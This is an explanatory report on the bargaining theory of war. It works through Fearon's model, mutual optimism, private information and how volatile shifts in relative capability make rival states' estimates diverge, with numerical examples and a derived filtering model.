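# How Shifting Power and Diverging Beliefs Cause Bargaining Between Rivals to Fail

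## Why war between rational rivals needs explaining

The bargaining theory of war treats armed conflict as a failed negotiation. Two states, or a government and a rebel movement, want the same thing, usually territory or influence. They can divide it by agreement or fight over it. Fighting kills people and destroys property, and it still ends with some division of whatever remains. An agreement that gave each side roughly the share it could expect to win by fighting should therefore leave both better off. Political scientists who use the theory try to explain why rivals sometimes fail to reach such an agreement.

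This way of thinking took hold in the 1990s. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, write that scholars before then looked for a motive, such as land, empire or a ruler's ego, and treated it as a sufficient explanation for war. But wars are rare even though such motives are common. Most pairs of states, including some with real conflicts of interest, never fight each other. Lake and Wan judge that the bargaining theory has now replaced the older view in widely used textbooks, and researchers apply it to civil wars, insurgencies and terrorism, and to how wars end as well as how they begin. Lake co-wrote one of those textbooks and acknowledges that he adopted the theory early, so he is not a neutral judge of its success, but it is still a leading account of war.

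### The basic model

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) sets out the standard version. Two states, A and B, want to divide a prize worth 1, such as a strip of territory of which A holds a share x and B holds the remaining 1 − x. If they fight, A wins the whole strip with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B, in the same units as the prize, and each side bears its cost whether it wins or loses.

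Slantchev (2014) derives the model line by line in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy* and lists the factors that determine p: the size and quality of the armed forces, the economies behind them and their ability to finance a war, the quality of command, and luck. This report uses "relative capability" to mean one side's military and economic strength compared with its rival's, which the models reduce to the single number p.

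A's expected value for war is the chance of winning everything, plus the chance of winning nothing, minus the cost:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c_A = p − c_A

The same sum for B gives 1 − p − c_B.

A can choose to fight, so A will refuse any settlement worth less than p − c_A. B will refuse any settlement that leaves it less than 1 − p − c_B, so B will not let A have more than p + c_B. Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B to war. The width of this bargaining range is c_A + c_B, so in this model a range exists whenever fighting costs anything.

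For example, suppose p = 0.6 and each side's cost of war is 0.1. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B, for a total of 0.8. A peaceful division shares out the full 1, including the 0.2 that fighting would destroy. The bargaining range for A's share runs from 0.5 to 0.7.

| Outcome | A gets | B gets | Who would rather fight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 0.50 | 0.30 | |
| A's share is 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 | A |
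| A's share is 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Neither |
| A's share is 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Neither |
| A's share is 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | B |

A settlement must fall within this range, but the range doesn't determine which one the rivals will choose. If A can grab land and leave B to choose between acquiescing and fighting, A will take 0.7. If B can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, B will offer only 0.5. The rivals can therefore haggle over the 0.2 that peace saves, and each has a reason to look tougher than it is.

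Raising p, A's chance of winning, from 0.6 to 0.9 moves the bargaining range to between 0.8 and 1 but leaves its width unchanged. Slantchev points out that even a state that is certain to lose keeps some leverage. With p = 1 and the same costs, conquest is worth only 0.9 to A, so B might keep as much as 0.1 because A would have to bear the costs of war to take everything. Lake and Wan conclude that power affects who gains relatively more from a settlement but does not affect the probability of war. In the basic model, then, an even balance of power is neither safer nor more dangerous than a lopsided one.

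Fearon measures the costs of war, c_A and c_B, relative to the value of the stakes. If two states have little to win from each other, these costs are large even when a war would do modest damage. If both desperately want the prize, the same damage counts for less and the bargaining range is narrower. War clearly destroys value on a large scale. In *The Price of War*, Federle, Meier and colleagues (2026) assembled data on 60 countries over 150 years and found that a war of average intensity is associated with a fall in output of close to 10 percent in the economy where the fighting takes place, and a rise in consumer prices of about 20 percent. Neighbours and trading partners suffer as well. These percentages can't be used as values for c_A because they describe national economies rather than shares of a disputed prize, but the argument only requires the costs to be greater than zero.

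Fearon needs three further assumptions. First, there must be a true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Second, leaders must not prefer a coin toss for the whole prize to getting half of it for certain. (If they strictly prefer the half, the range is wider and exists even when war costs nothing.) Third, the prize must divide finely enough for some feasible split to fall inside the range.

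### What stops rivals from settling?

War is wasteful after the fact because, whatever the outcome, both sides would have been better off agreeing to it without fighting. They know this before they start, so Fearon asked what prevents rivals from reaching an agreement in advance that spares them the costs of war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls this the inefficiency puzzle. Scholars of law and economics had studied the similar question of why anyone goes to trial when settling would save both parties the legal fees.

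A common explanation for war is anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could enforce agreements between them. Kenneth Waltz argued in 1959 that "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it". This explains why states can use force, but not why a state would choose war when a less destructive option is available, and Fearon objects that the usual versions of the argument leave that choice unexplained. The security dilemma, in which one state makes its neighbour less safe by arming for its own safety, does not help much either, because the neighbour's insecurity does not show whether a deal exists. Anarchy does matter, but an explanation of war has to show which agreements it undermines, and how.

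An expected gain over the status quo, another common answer, does not explain why states fight, because they should compare war with the best deal the rival would accept. Suppose A holds only 0.4 of the strip today. War is worth 0.5 to A, so A expects to gain by fighting. But war is worth only 0.3 to B, so B would rather hand over land, up to the point where A holds 0.7. B therefore moves the border in response to A's threat, and neither side has a reason to fight once the new border is on offer. Both sides also cannot expect to gain at once if they agree on p, because their values for war add up to 0.8 and their present holdings add up to 1.

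Some causes of war lie outside the main argument, such as a prize that cannot be divided. The dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War was about which prince should sit on the Spanish throne, which two princes could not share. Fearon accepts the logic but doubts that it explains much, since states can usually compensate each other or link one issue to another. Powell goes further and argues that even when the prize is indivisible, there is an agreement both sides prefer to war. Suppose A and B draw lots for the whole prize, and A has a 0.6 chance of winning. The draw is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, while war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so both prefer the draw. The difficulty is getting the loser to hand over the prize, which is a problem of keeping promises.

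Leaders may also escape the costs of the wars they order. If a ruler collects the spoils while soldiers and taxpayers bear the losses, or fears being thrown out of office for keeping the peace, war can serve the ruler's interests even when it does not serve the country's. Fearon thinks such cases are very important in practice, but he sets them aside to find out what could go wrong between states that do take the costs of war into account. This report also sets aside indivisible prizes and sheltered leaders, because neither depends on a change in either side's strength.

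A stronger objection is that leaders do not calculate at all. In *Why Nations Still Fight*, Lebow (2025) studied significant uses of armed force between states since 1945 and found miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of them. Leaders often ignored available information that would have corrected the mistake. In many cases he found no sign that the side that started the fighting had tried to assess the balance of power. If he is right, this is a serious problem for any explanation that depends on careful estimates of p. It is less of a problem for the puzzle itself, because a careless leader who starts a costly war still passes up a better deal. Fearon defends the rational case as a benchmark, because it is hard to say how much of any actual war to blame on muddled thinking without knowing what would cause war between clear-headed rivals.

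### Where changing strength comes in

If A grows stronger in the same example, so that p rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the bargaining range moves from 0.5–0.7 to 0.7–0.9. A would now rather fight than accept a border at 0.6, which both sides once preferred to war. But B would rather redraw the border than fight, for the same reason as before, so the rivals can settle somewhere in the new range. If both sides see a change in relative capability clearly and expect no further change, it moves the border but need not start a war.

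For war to occur, something has to interfere with that adjustment. The result is generally called bargaining breakdown, in which the rivals fail to reach or keep any settlement in the range, or come to believe the range no longer exists, and conflict follows. Fearon argues that essentially two things can cause this between rational states.

One cause of bargaining failure is diverging beliefs. Each side has private information, meaning it knows something about its own strength or willingness to fight that the other does not. Because each wants a better deal, neither can simply take the other's word. If the two sides perceive a change in relative capability differently, their estimates of p, the probability that a given side would win a war, could move so far apart that no split looks acceptable to both. This is most obvious under mutual optimism, when the two sides' estimates of their own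 chances of winning add up to more than one.

The other is a commitment problem, in which a settlement fails because one side would later gain by breaking it and no authority could stop it. If both sides foresee a change in their relative capability, the growing side's promises could be worthless, since it will be able to demand more once it is stronger. Its rival may then choose preventive war, a war begun now because the attacker expects its position to be worse later.

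Diverging beliefs and shifting power are easy to confuse because "the balance of power is changing" can describe either. Rivals with diverging beliefs disagree about how strong they are now. When power is shifting, they may agree completely about both their current and future strength, and that agreement is part of what makes the situation dangerous.

A power shift is a change in relative capability over time from any source, such as economic growth, a new technology or a military build-up. The rising state is the one that expects its relative capability to grow, and the declining state is the one whose relative capability will shrink. Volatility is the size of the unpredictable part of such changes. If everybody knows that p will go from 0.6 to 0.7 next year, there is a power shift but no volatility. If p is equally likely to go from 0.6 to 0.5 or to 0.7, the expected shift is zero but there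 is volatility, and there is more of it if the possibilities are 0.3 and 0.9.

Taylor (2024) models this kind of uncertainty in *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty*. A government offers a rebel group a share of the country's resources. After a random shock makes the rebels stronger or weaker, the two sides decide whether to honour the split or fight. Taylor measures the uncertainty by the range of possible shocks. Both sides know that range beforehand and see the shock when it arrives, so this volatility is different from private information, though people call both "uncertainty". Sharing intelligence could in principle eliminate private information, but neither side could learn from it which way a future shock will go.

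## How disagreement about relative strength prevents a settlement

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". A state that expects to do well in a war will demand a lot to stay out of it. If its rival also expects to do well, at least one of them must be wrong, but their demands can still add up to more than there is to divide. This has become one of the most widely accepted explanations of war. But it needs an account of how two sensible governments could both become so confident, and why talking to each other doesn't correct the mistake.

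### When the bargaining range disappears

In the basic model both sides agreed on A's chance of winning. Suppose instead that A puts its own chance at p and B puts its own chance at r. If they agreed, r would equal 1 − p. A still refuses any share below p − c_A, and B refuses any share below r − c_B. The whole prize is worth 1, so no split satisfies both when

(p − c_A) + (r − c_B) > 1

which rearranges to

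p + r − 1 > c_A + c_B

The left side is the amount by which the two estimates overshoot one, and the right side is the total cost of war. A settlement can therefore survive some mutual optimism, as long as the overshoot is no bigger than the cost of fighting. With costs of 0.1 each:

| A's estimate of its own chance | B's estimate of its own chance | A's minimum share | B's minimum share | Total | Is there a deal? |
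|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 | Yes |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 | Yes, but the range is a quarter as wide |
| 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.05 | No |
| 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.05 | No |

Two sides can be mutually optimistic even when one expects to lose. In the last row, A expects to lose and would settle for a quarter of the strip, but B is so confident that it won't leave A even that much.

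In Fearon's example, two players can split $100 if they agree on how, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it. If both think the fight is a coin toss, fighting is worth $30 to each, so any split that gives each player at least $30 is acceptable to both. If each is certain of winning, fighting is worth $80 to each, so no split of the $100 can give both players enough to settle.

Slantchev separates how much the rivals disagree from how much the disagreement matters. Imagine that A has a missile nobody has used in battle. A's chance of winning is p_H if the missile works and p_L if it doesn't. A believes it works with probability q_A, and B believes it works with probability q_B. In this case the range vanishes when

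(q_A − q_B) × (p_H − p_L) > c_A + c_B

Suppose the missile would raise A's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.8 if it works, and A is 90 percent sure that it will, while B thinks the chance is 30 percent. Their estimates of A's chance of winning then differ by 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which is more than the 0.2 that war would cost, so there is no deal. Disagreement about an untested weapon is more likely to prevent a settlement when the weapon could have a large effect on who wins. If the missile could only raise A's chance from 0.4 to 0.6, the same disagreement would produce a gap of 0.12, and a deal would still be possible.

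Even when the rivals see no split that both would prefer to war, such splits still exist. Fearon points out that rational leaders should know this, but they can't tell which splits those are.

### Where conflicting estimates come from

Fearon considers three ways two governments could reach conflicting estimates. One is emotion. Leaders may come to believe their own nationalist rhetoric about their soldiers' courage, for example. Blainey attributed much of the optimism to "moods which cannot be grounded in fact", although political scientists usually treat his argument as a rational explanation of war.

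Rivals may also disagree about their relative strength because war is hard to predict. Analysts in two countries could study the same new technology, doctrine or tactic and reach different conclusions about what it would do in battle. Finally, one side may have private information, such as secret war plans, the real quality of its troops, its public's willingness to put up with a long war, or what an ally has promised to do.

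Fearon counts only private information as a fully rational source of disagreement. He uses the game theorist John Harsanyi's strict but standard definition of rationality, under which two rational people with the same information must reach the same probabilities. Game theorists build this into their models by assuming a common prior, which means that rivals start from the same beliefs and differ only because they have seen different evidence. Under this definition, analysts who read the same reports and still disagree must differ in their ability to handle a complicated problem. Fearon finds this entirely plausible but classes it as bounded rationality, meaning reasoning limited by what people can work out.

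In 1976 Robert Aumann, another game theorist, concluded that rational people with a common prior can't "agree to disagree". Suppose A announces that it has a 0.65 chance of winning and B announces 0.60, and each knows that the other is rational and honest. A can infer from B's figure that B has seen something encouraging, so A should become less confident. B should do the same after hearing A's figure. Their estimates can't go on adding up to 1.25 once each knows what the other thinks and why it should affect their own estimate.

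Private information therefore only partly explains why rivals fight instead of settling. Each leader should doubt an estimate that leaves out what the other side knows, and both would gain by pooling their evidence, because a shared estimate would reveal deals that both prefer to war.

### Why rivals don't pool what they know

Each rival has a reason to exaggerate because it wants better terms. Suppose B could announce which interests it would fight for, and A took smaller slices of territory after tougher announcements. Then B would make the toughest announcement whether or not it meant it. A knows this, so A learns nothing. Fearon shows that when B loses nothing by making an announcement, the announcement generally changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war. During the July 1914 crisis, German leaders heard repeatedly that Russia would fight if Austria attacked Serbia. Germany's foreign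 secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, dismissed such warnings in advance as "blustering".

To be believed, a government has to do something that a weaker or less determined one would not. It can build weapons, mobilise troops, sign alliance treaties, support forces abroad, or stake its domestic reputation on a promise to fight. Some of these signals work because they create a risk of war, which a government that doesn't want to fight will be less willing to run. An attempt to correct a rival's optimism can therefore start a war. Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, treat this as one of the ways optimism leads to fighting.

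A strong state may also have a reason to look weak. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, and most European observers agreed. Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The two sides' estimates of their own chances therefore added up to far more than 100 percent. Fearon traces much of this gap to private information. Japanese intelligence clearly understood Russian weaknesses in the region, and Japan's leaders knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved their own army. They had repeatedly offered Russia compromises over Korea and Manchuria, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of their troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

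Slantchev describes a starker case from the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950 the United States wanted to know whether China would fight if American forces invaded North Korea. It flew reconnaissance missions, watched Beijing for preparations against air raids, and questioned allies with links to China. It found nothing, took this as a sign of weakness, and invaded. China had moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea by marching them at night. Slantchev thinks the United States would have stayed out if it had seen them. But it might have bombed them instead, and China had no air cover. Hiding the soldiers protected them but made war almost certain.

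Fighting can supply the information that diplomacy didn't, because an army's performance depends on what it can do, whatever its government has claimed. Each battle changes both sides' estimates of their relative strength, but the result is an imperfect guide because luck also affects who wins. When the estimates get close enough, the bargaining range reappears and the war can end before either army is destroyed. Fearon suggests that a rising state might even seek a war to prove that it is stronger than others realise, and that a state in apparent decline might fight to show that it has more strength left than they think.

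### War when both sides agree on their strength

Fearon shows that uncertainty about a rival's willingness to fight can be enough to cause a war. Blainey's claim is therefore too strong if it means that wars require a disagreement about strength.

Suppose both sides agree that A has a 0.6 chance of winning, and A's cost of war is 0.1. A can seize territory and leave B to choose between accepting the new border and fighting. B's cost of war is either 0.1 or 0.3, and only B knows which. If A takes 0.7 of the strip, B accepts either way. If A takes 0.9, B accepts only if its cost is 0.3, and otherwise goes to war, which is worth 0.5 to A. If A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B's cost is high, taking 0.9 gives A an average of

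0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74

That is more than the 0.7 A could get without risk, so A accepts a 40 percent chance of war. Political scientists call this the risk-return trade-off. A bigger demand gives A a better settlement if B accepts it, but also makes B more likely to refuse. A would know exactly how much to demand if it could believe what B says about B's costs, so it takes this risk for lack of reliable information, not because it is reckless or deluded.

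The same trade-off appears when one side doesn't know how strong the other is. Slantchev and Tarar use a model in which the side that likes the present border makes a single offer, and the side that wants to change it accepts or fights. Let B make the offer. A knows whether it is strong, with a 0.7 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.4 chance. War costs each side 0.1. A strong A will accept 0.6 of the strip, and a weak A will accept 0.3. B could offer 0.6 and be sure of keeping 0.4. Or B could offer 0.3 and keep 0.7 if A turns out to be weak, but end up in a war worth only 0.2 if A is strong. B makes the generous offer only if its belief that A is strong exceeds

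(p_H − p_L) ÷ (p_H − p_L + c_A + c_B) = 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6

If B thinks the chances are even, it makes the smaller offer, which gives it 0.45 on average, and war follows half the time.

In this example, there is still a range of splits that both sides would prefer to war. B puts its own chance of winning at 0.45, the average of 0.3 and 0.6. If A is strong, the two sides' estimates add up to 1.15, which exceeds 1 by less than the 0.2 that war would cost. Given their beliefs, both would therefore prefer any share for A between 0.6 and 0.65 to war. B passes up those splits in the hope of a better one. Disagreement rules out every deal only when the excess is larger than the cost of war, but war can start when the disagreement is much smaller.

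This also makes such wars hard to foresee. B makes the same offer whether A is weak or strong, but a weak A accepts it and a strong A fights. *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues more generally that any uncertainty used to explain war must also exist between states that don't fight. If it existed only between states about to fight, they could tell that war was coming and settle.

### Should rational rivals lose their optimism before they fight?

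Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argue that the standard account of optimism is incoherent. They begin with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number, then simultaneously announce whether they want to play. If both do, each pays a small fee, and the player with the higher number gains 1 while the other loses 1. If they tie, they lose only the fee. If either declines, neither gains or loses anything.

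Alice might think that a 4 is good enough to play, since it beats three of Bob's six possible numbers and loses to only two. But Bob will reason the same way and play only with a 4 or higher. A 4 can't beat any of those numbers, so Alice should wait for a 5. Bob will also wait for a 5, so Alice's 5 can then only tie or lose. If both play only with a 6, they will always tie and pay the fee for nothing, so neither plays, whatever they roll.

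Fey and Ramsay prove a general version for war. They assume that rivals share a common prior, that war begins only if both stand firm, and that both know it when war is about to begin. Either side can choose a settlement instead, on terms that may reflect the true balance of strength but not who backed down. Now take the average over all the situations in which war would occur. On that average, A's chance of winning must be at least its share in the settlement plus its cost of war, or A would have settled. The same goes for B. The two chances of winning add up to 1, and so do the two shares, so adding the requirements together gives

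1 ≥ 1 + c_A + c_B

which is impossible when war costs anything. A rival's willingness to fight is evidence about its strength, and rational leaders who take that evidence seriously can't both go on preferring war. Fey and Ramsay show that the result survives some flawed reasoning, including leaders who ignore bad news.

War does happen in the bargaining example above, where B offers 0.3 and a strong A refuses. Fey and Ramsay reply that it happens only because the rules of the game don't allow B another offer, not because of optimism. B learns from the refusal that A is strong, and would now offer 0.6, which leaves B 0.4 instead of the 0.2 it can expect from war. If the two had a "hot line", B would use it to make that offer.

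Slantchev and Tarar respond by building a game with a hot line. Whenever A rejects an offer and wants to fight, B can choose to keep talking. War never occurs, but the border never moves. B likes the present border and can always prevent an attack by proposing more talks, so it has no reason to concede anything, even to an A that would do much better by fighting. Slantchev and Tarar call this result "substantively silly" and find the same feature in Fey and Ramsay's own model. Suppose war is worth 0.25 to each side and the settlement procedure gives B 0.8 and A 0.2. A would rather fight, but B can impose the settlement just by asking for it. Peace follows even when both sides have complete information, so it doesn't depend on correcting anyone's optimism.

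Slantchev and Tarar also argue that B can remain optimistic after a refusal. Suppose A's chance of winning could be 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. B may start with the lowest offer that a weak A would accept. If A refuses, B learns that A isn't weak, but may still think that A is probably only moderately strong. Given another chance, B would make a middling offer, which the strongest A would also reject.

Fey and Ramsay adapted their theorem from economic results about trade in risky assets, but the analogy with dice and trade is misleading because someone who declines a bet or a trade keeps what they have, while a state that declines to fight may still be invaded. A trader with good information also wants to look uninformed so that the other person will trade, whereas in a crisis a strong state generally wants to look strong, and so does a weak one that is bluffing. A state's willingness to fight is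 therefore much weaker evidence that it is strong than a player's willingness to bet is that they rolled high.

The disagreement is partly over how to define mutual optimism. Fey and Ramsay ask whether both sides are optimistic at the instant before fighting starts. Slantchev and Tarar ask whether B was confident enough to make the risky offer, and by that standard war occurs in their simple model exactly when both sides are optimistic. On the more important question of how wars start, Slantchev and Tarar have the better argument, because an attacker does not need its victim's consent. Fey and Ramsay chose their assumptions to isolate optimism from other causes, and never said that those assumptions fit every crisis. Their theorem rules out the simple story in which two rational governments both choose war just because both are confident. For their confidence to lead to war, something such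 as bluffing or a risky final offer must also stop them from learning enough from each other in time.

### Rivals who start from different beliefs

Aumann's result and Fey and Ramsay's theorem both depend on the common prior. Without it, A needn't treat B's confidence as evidence, because A can attribute it to B's mistaken view of how wars work.

Smith and Stam (2006), in *Divergent Beliefs in “Bargaining and the Nature of War”*, defend a model of this kind that they had published two years earlier. In the model, two rational nations hold different prior beliefs about which would win if they fought to a decisive end, and this difference is one of the basic potential causes of war. Smith and Stam wanted to know how such rivals might settle their disagreement during a war. They argue for dropping the common prior because real governments draw different conclusions from the same events. For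 example, two countries might see a new weapon used in somebody else's war and disagree about what it would do in a war between them.

Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, object that two rational countries with the same priors can start out agreeing on their chances and then disagree after learning the same news. They imagine six equally likely scenarios, in two of which A would beat B. Each country has private information that narrows the six down to three, but not the same three. Each list includes one scenario in which A wins, so both countries put A's chance at one in three. Both then learn that a particular scenario, in which A loses, is false. A had already ruled it out, so its estimate stays at one in three. B hadn't, and is left with two scenarios, so B now puts A's chance at one in two.

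In that example, the news makes B more cautious and a deal easier. But if B won in the two scenarios, then after the same news A would put its chance of winning at two-thirds and B would put its own at a half. These add up to about 1.17, so public news can create mutual optimism where there was none.

Fey and Ramsay's more basic objection is that different priors explain too little. They argue that differences arising from education, culture or experience are differences in information, which a common prior can accommodate, and that it is unclear what any other differences would be. They suggest that saying nations fight because they started with different beliefs is close to saying that nations fight because they like to. Smith and Stam reply that assuming different priors is useful for the problem they set out to study.

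Whether a model assumes different priors or imperfect reasoning matters less than the argument suggests. Fey and Ramsay (2007) prove that any model with different priors and perfect reasoning has an equivalent with a common prior and imperfect reasoning, and vice versa. They describe the difference as largely one of taste. They also accept that some differences in prior beliefs would allow wars caused by optimism, even under their own strict rules. Fearon treated experts who study the same weapon and disagree about it as boundedly rational, and set them aside, but their disagreement is a possible cause of war under either description. Common sense suggests that such disagreements will be more frequent when the weapons are new.

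### Optimism between unequal powers

Wars happen between very unequal states, even though mutual optimism seems least likely when one side is obviously much stronger. *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* (Debs 2024) lists the Soviet Union and Finland in 1939, the United States and Japan in 1941, and the United States and Iraq in 1990 and 2003. In each case, the stronger state had at least three times the material capabilities of the weaker one on a widely used index. The ratio for Russia and Ukraine before the 2022 invasion was about five.

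Debs's explanation is that the two sides can be optimistic about different things. In the model, a strong state A and a weak state B divide a prize in each of two periods. A makes an offer, and if B rejects it, they fight. If the fighting is decisive, the winner takes the prize in both periods; otherwise, A makes a new offer in the second period. Each side is uncertain about the other's capabilities and about its resolve, meaning its willingness to bear the costs of fighting.

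Under some conditions, A opens with a harsh offer, which B accepts only if it has both low capabilities and low resolve. If B refuses, A hopes that B's forces will collapse in the first round, so that it never has to make concessions again. B hopes to survive the first round and then find that A is tired of the war and ready to offer more. Both can see that A is stronger, but they disagree about whether the war will last long enough for A's resolve to matter, and about how much resolve A has.

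In this model, unlike the basic one, the balance of power affects the chance of war. A large lead makes war more tempting to A because a quick victory would remove the need to bargain in the second period. A more familiar explanation is that weak states fight because they can't trust a strong state to stop at its present demands. Debs finds this insufficient on its own because B can insist on better terms now to make up for worse ones later.

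The model also helps explain why neither side learns enough from the other's readiness to fight. A makes the same harsh opening offer whether its resolve is high or low, so B can't infer from it how soon A will tire. B's refusal rules out only that B is both weak and irresolute. B could still have a resolute government and a fragile army, so A can go to war hoping that army will collapse. Debs uses this logic to reinterpret the Pacific War of 1941–1945. A single war chosen as an illustration can't show how often the pattern occurs, but the model shows that both sides can be optimistic even when the gap in strength is large and obvious.

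## Why fast or erratic change makes rivals' estimates diverge

Two countries that faced each other for decades with the same armies and economies would disagree less and less about their relative strength. *War Is in the Error Term* compares this to a poker game in which each player always keeps the same cards. The players soon learn who holds what, and betting becomes pointless. A change in relative capability is like a new deal, after which each government knows more about its own strength than about its rival's. If their estimates then diverge by enough to outweigh the cost of war, no settlement will look acceptable to both.

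### How change pulls estimates apart

Change makes old evidence less useful. Governments judge each other's strength partly by past wars and by counts of soldiers, ships and aircraft. If a rival's forces are much as they were ten years ago, ten years of reports help show how strong it is today, and the errors in individual reports tend to cancel out. If the rival rebuilt its army last year, only the most recent reports are much help. When two intelligence services each rely on a few reports, and not the same ones, their estimates will usually differ more than if each had many years of reports to use.

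Political upheaval can have the same effect. After a revolution toppled the Shah of Iran in 1979, what people knew about the country under his rule became a poor guide to how it would fight. Slantchev describes how Saddam Hussein saw a government in chaos and invaded in 1980 to annex an oil-rich province. The Iranians put aside their differences and fought for eight years.

Each side also tends to learn about its own new capabilities before its rival does, because it sees its own weapons tests and exercises. This learning may still take effort, since generals sometimes hide bad news from politicians. In *Learning When to Fight*, Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026) treat learning about one's own strength as a choice that requires money and effort. They note that one purpose of Russia's Zapad exercises in 1999 was to assess how aggressive Russian foreign policy should be.

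In their model, one state makes a single offer to another, which may have secretly paid to learn its own strength. Suppose B makes the offer, war costs each side 0.1, and A's chance of winning is equally likely to be anything from 0.35 to 0.65. If neither side knows more than that, war is worth 0.4 to A on average, so B offers 0.4 and A accepts. If B expects A to know its exact strength, B's best offer is 0.45, which A refuses a third of the time, leading to war. If a new weapon widens the range to between 0.2 and 0.8, B's best offer to an informed A falls to 0.3, and war follows two-thirds of the time. Gibilisco and colleagues find that more uncertainty about relative capability makes war more likely, and that more uncertainty can make peace more likely only when enough of it concerns A's private cost of fighting.

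States could close this gap by showing each other what they have, but they often prefer not to. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) model two states that start with no secrets and then invest in their armed forces. Each has an incentive to keep the other guessing about its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war. Some weapons also stop working once the enemy understands them. CSIS, a Washington research institute, calls these capabilities "clandestine" in a glossary, because an adversary that has seen them in use can develop countermeasures.

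Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, objects that soldiers and leaders have often found easy and convincing ways to reveal their capabilities. During difficult negotiations with Russia in 1887, for example, Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador a copy of Germany's secret treaty with Austria. But a weapon that depends on surprise, unlike a treaty, becomes less useful once a rival knows about it, so Lindsey's point probably applies better to allies and troop numbers than to new technology.

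Even governments with the same information can disagree about an untested technology, because they have different theories of how a war would go. In Slantchev's example, one state builds its army around rapid attack while its rival develops tactics to stop one. Each believes in its own doctrine, and no battle has yet shown which is right.

Battles can eventually settle such arguments. Gibilisco and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Tchaouchev, which found that early uncertainty about how well gunpowder artillery worked fuelled conflict in the fifteenth century, and that later battlefield demonstrations reduced conflict by bringing states' beliefs into line. This suggests that disagreement about a new weapon is temporary, as long as the weapon stays in service long enough for everybody to see what it does. If newer weapons keep replacing it, states will always have an untested weapon to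 disagree about.

Finally, rivals may give different weights to the same indicators, so they can disagree even when the balance of forces stays the same. In 416 BC the Athenians demanded the surrender of Melos, a small neutral island. The Athenians pointed to their overwhelming numbers, while the Melians trusted in the gods and the justice of their cause, and hoped for Spartan help.

Rapid change makes such differences matter more, because indicators that used to move together may stop doing so. Suppose A has 70 percent of the two sides' combined economic output, half of their weapons and 30 percent of their research. A gives output a weight of 60 percent and the other two 20 percent each, so it calculates its own share of total strength as 0.58. B gives research the 60 percent and the other two 20 percent each, so it calculates A's share as 0.42 and its own as 0.58. If each side took its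 own share as its chance of winning, the two estimates would add up to 1.16, and the excess of 0.16 would use up most of a bargaining range of 0.2. If A had half of everything, the choice of weights would make no difference. Research can take years to turn into weapons, so a country that is changing quickly may look strong on one measure and weak on another, and the usual measures may not capture a new technology such as AI.

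Researchers have studied the effects of uncertainty more than its origins. In *The Determinants of Uncertainty in International Relations*, Kaplow and Gartzke (2021) argue that the uncertainty of an assessment depends on both the characteristics of the state being assessed and the wider strategic environment. They test this with new measures of uncertainty derived from public estimates of countries' military capabilities. These measures help identify which countries are hard to assess, but they are less direct evidence of how far two rival governments' estimates diverge, because the estimates that matter most in a crisis are usually secret.

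### A worked example

The following example is this report's own illustration. Let A's true strength relative to B be a number that follows a random walk, which means that it goes up or down by an unpredictable amount each year. The variance of that yearly step is q, so q measures volatility. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, gives a typical distance.)

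Each year A and B each get one reading of A's relative strength from their own spies and analysts. The readings are right on average, but each contains a random error with a variance of 1, and the two sides' errors are independent. Each side then moves its estimate part of the way towards its new reading:

new estimate = (1 − K) × old estimate + K × new reading

K is the weight on the new reading. After enough years, the value of K that makes each side's estimate as accurate as possible settles at the positive solution of

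K² + qK − q = 0

If strength never changes, q is zero and K falls to zero, because a long record is more informative than any single reading. As q rises, K gets closer to 1, because old readings describe a balance of strength that no longer exists.

Now compare the two estimates. Both sides are tracking the same true strength, so it cancels out when one estimate is subtracted from the other, and only the errors remain. Each year the old gap shrinks to 1 − K of its size, and the new readings add K times the difference between their errors. That difference has a variance of 2. The variance of the gap, D, therefore settles where

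D = (1 − K)² × D + 2K²

which gives

D = 2K ÷ (2 − K)

| Volatility (q) | Weight on the new reading (K) | Typical gap between estimates | Chance that A rates itself more than 1 above B's estimate of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.32 | Under 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 4% |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 15% |
| 10 | 0.92 | 1.30 | 22% |

The typical gap is the standard deviation, and the last column assumes normally distributed errors. A gap can prevent a deal only when A rates itself higher than B rates it. Half the time A rates itself lower, which makes a deal easier. If the cost of war is just enough to offset a gap of 1, disagreement rules out a deal in fewer than one year in a thousand when q is 0.01, and in about one year in seven when q is 1.

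The rivals in this example diverge because they sensibly trust old evidence less when change speeds up. If volatility rose from 0.01 to 1 and both sides kept trusting old evidence as much as before, their estimates would stay about 0.32 apart, but each would typically be wrong by about 2.1, compared with 0.8 if it had adjusted.

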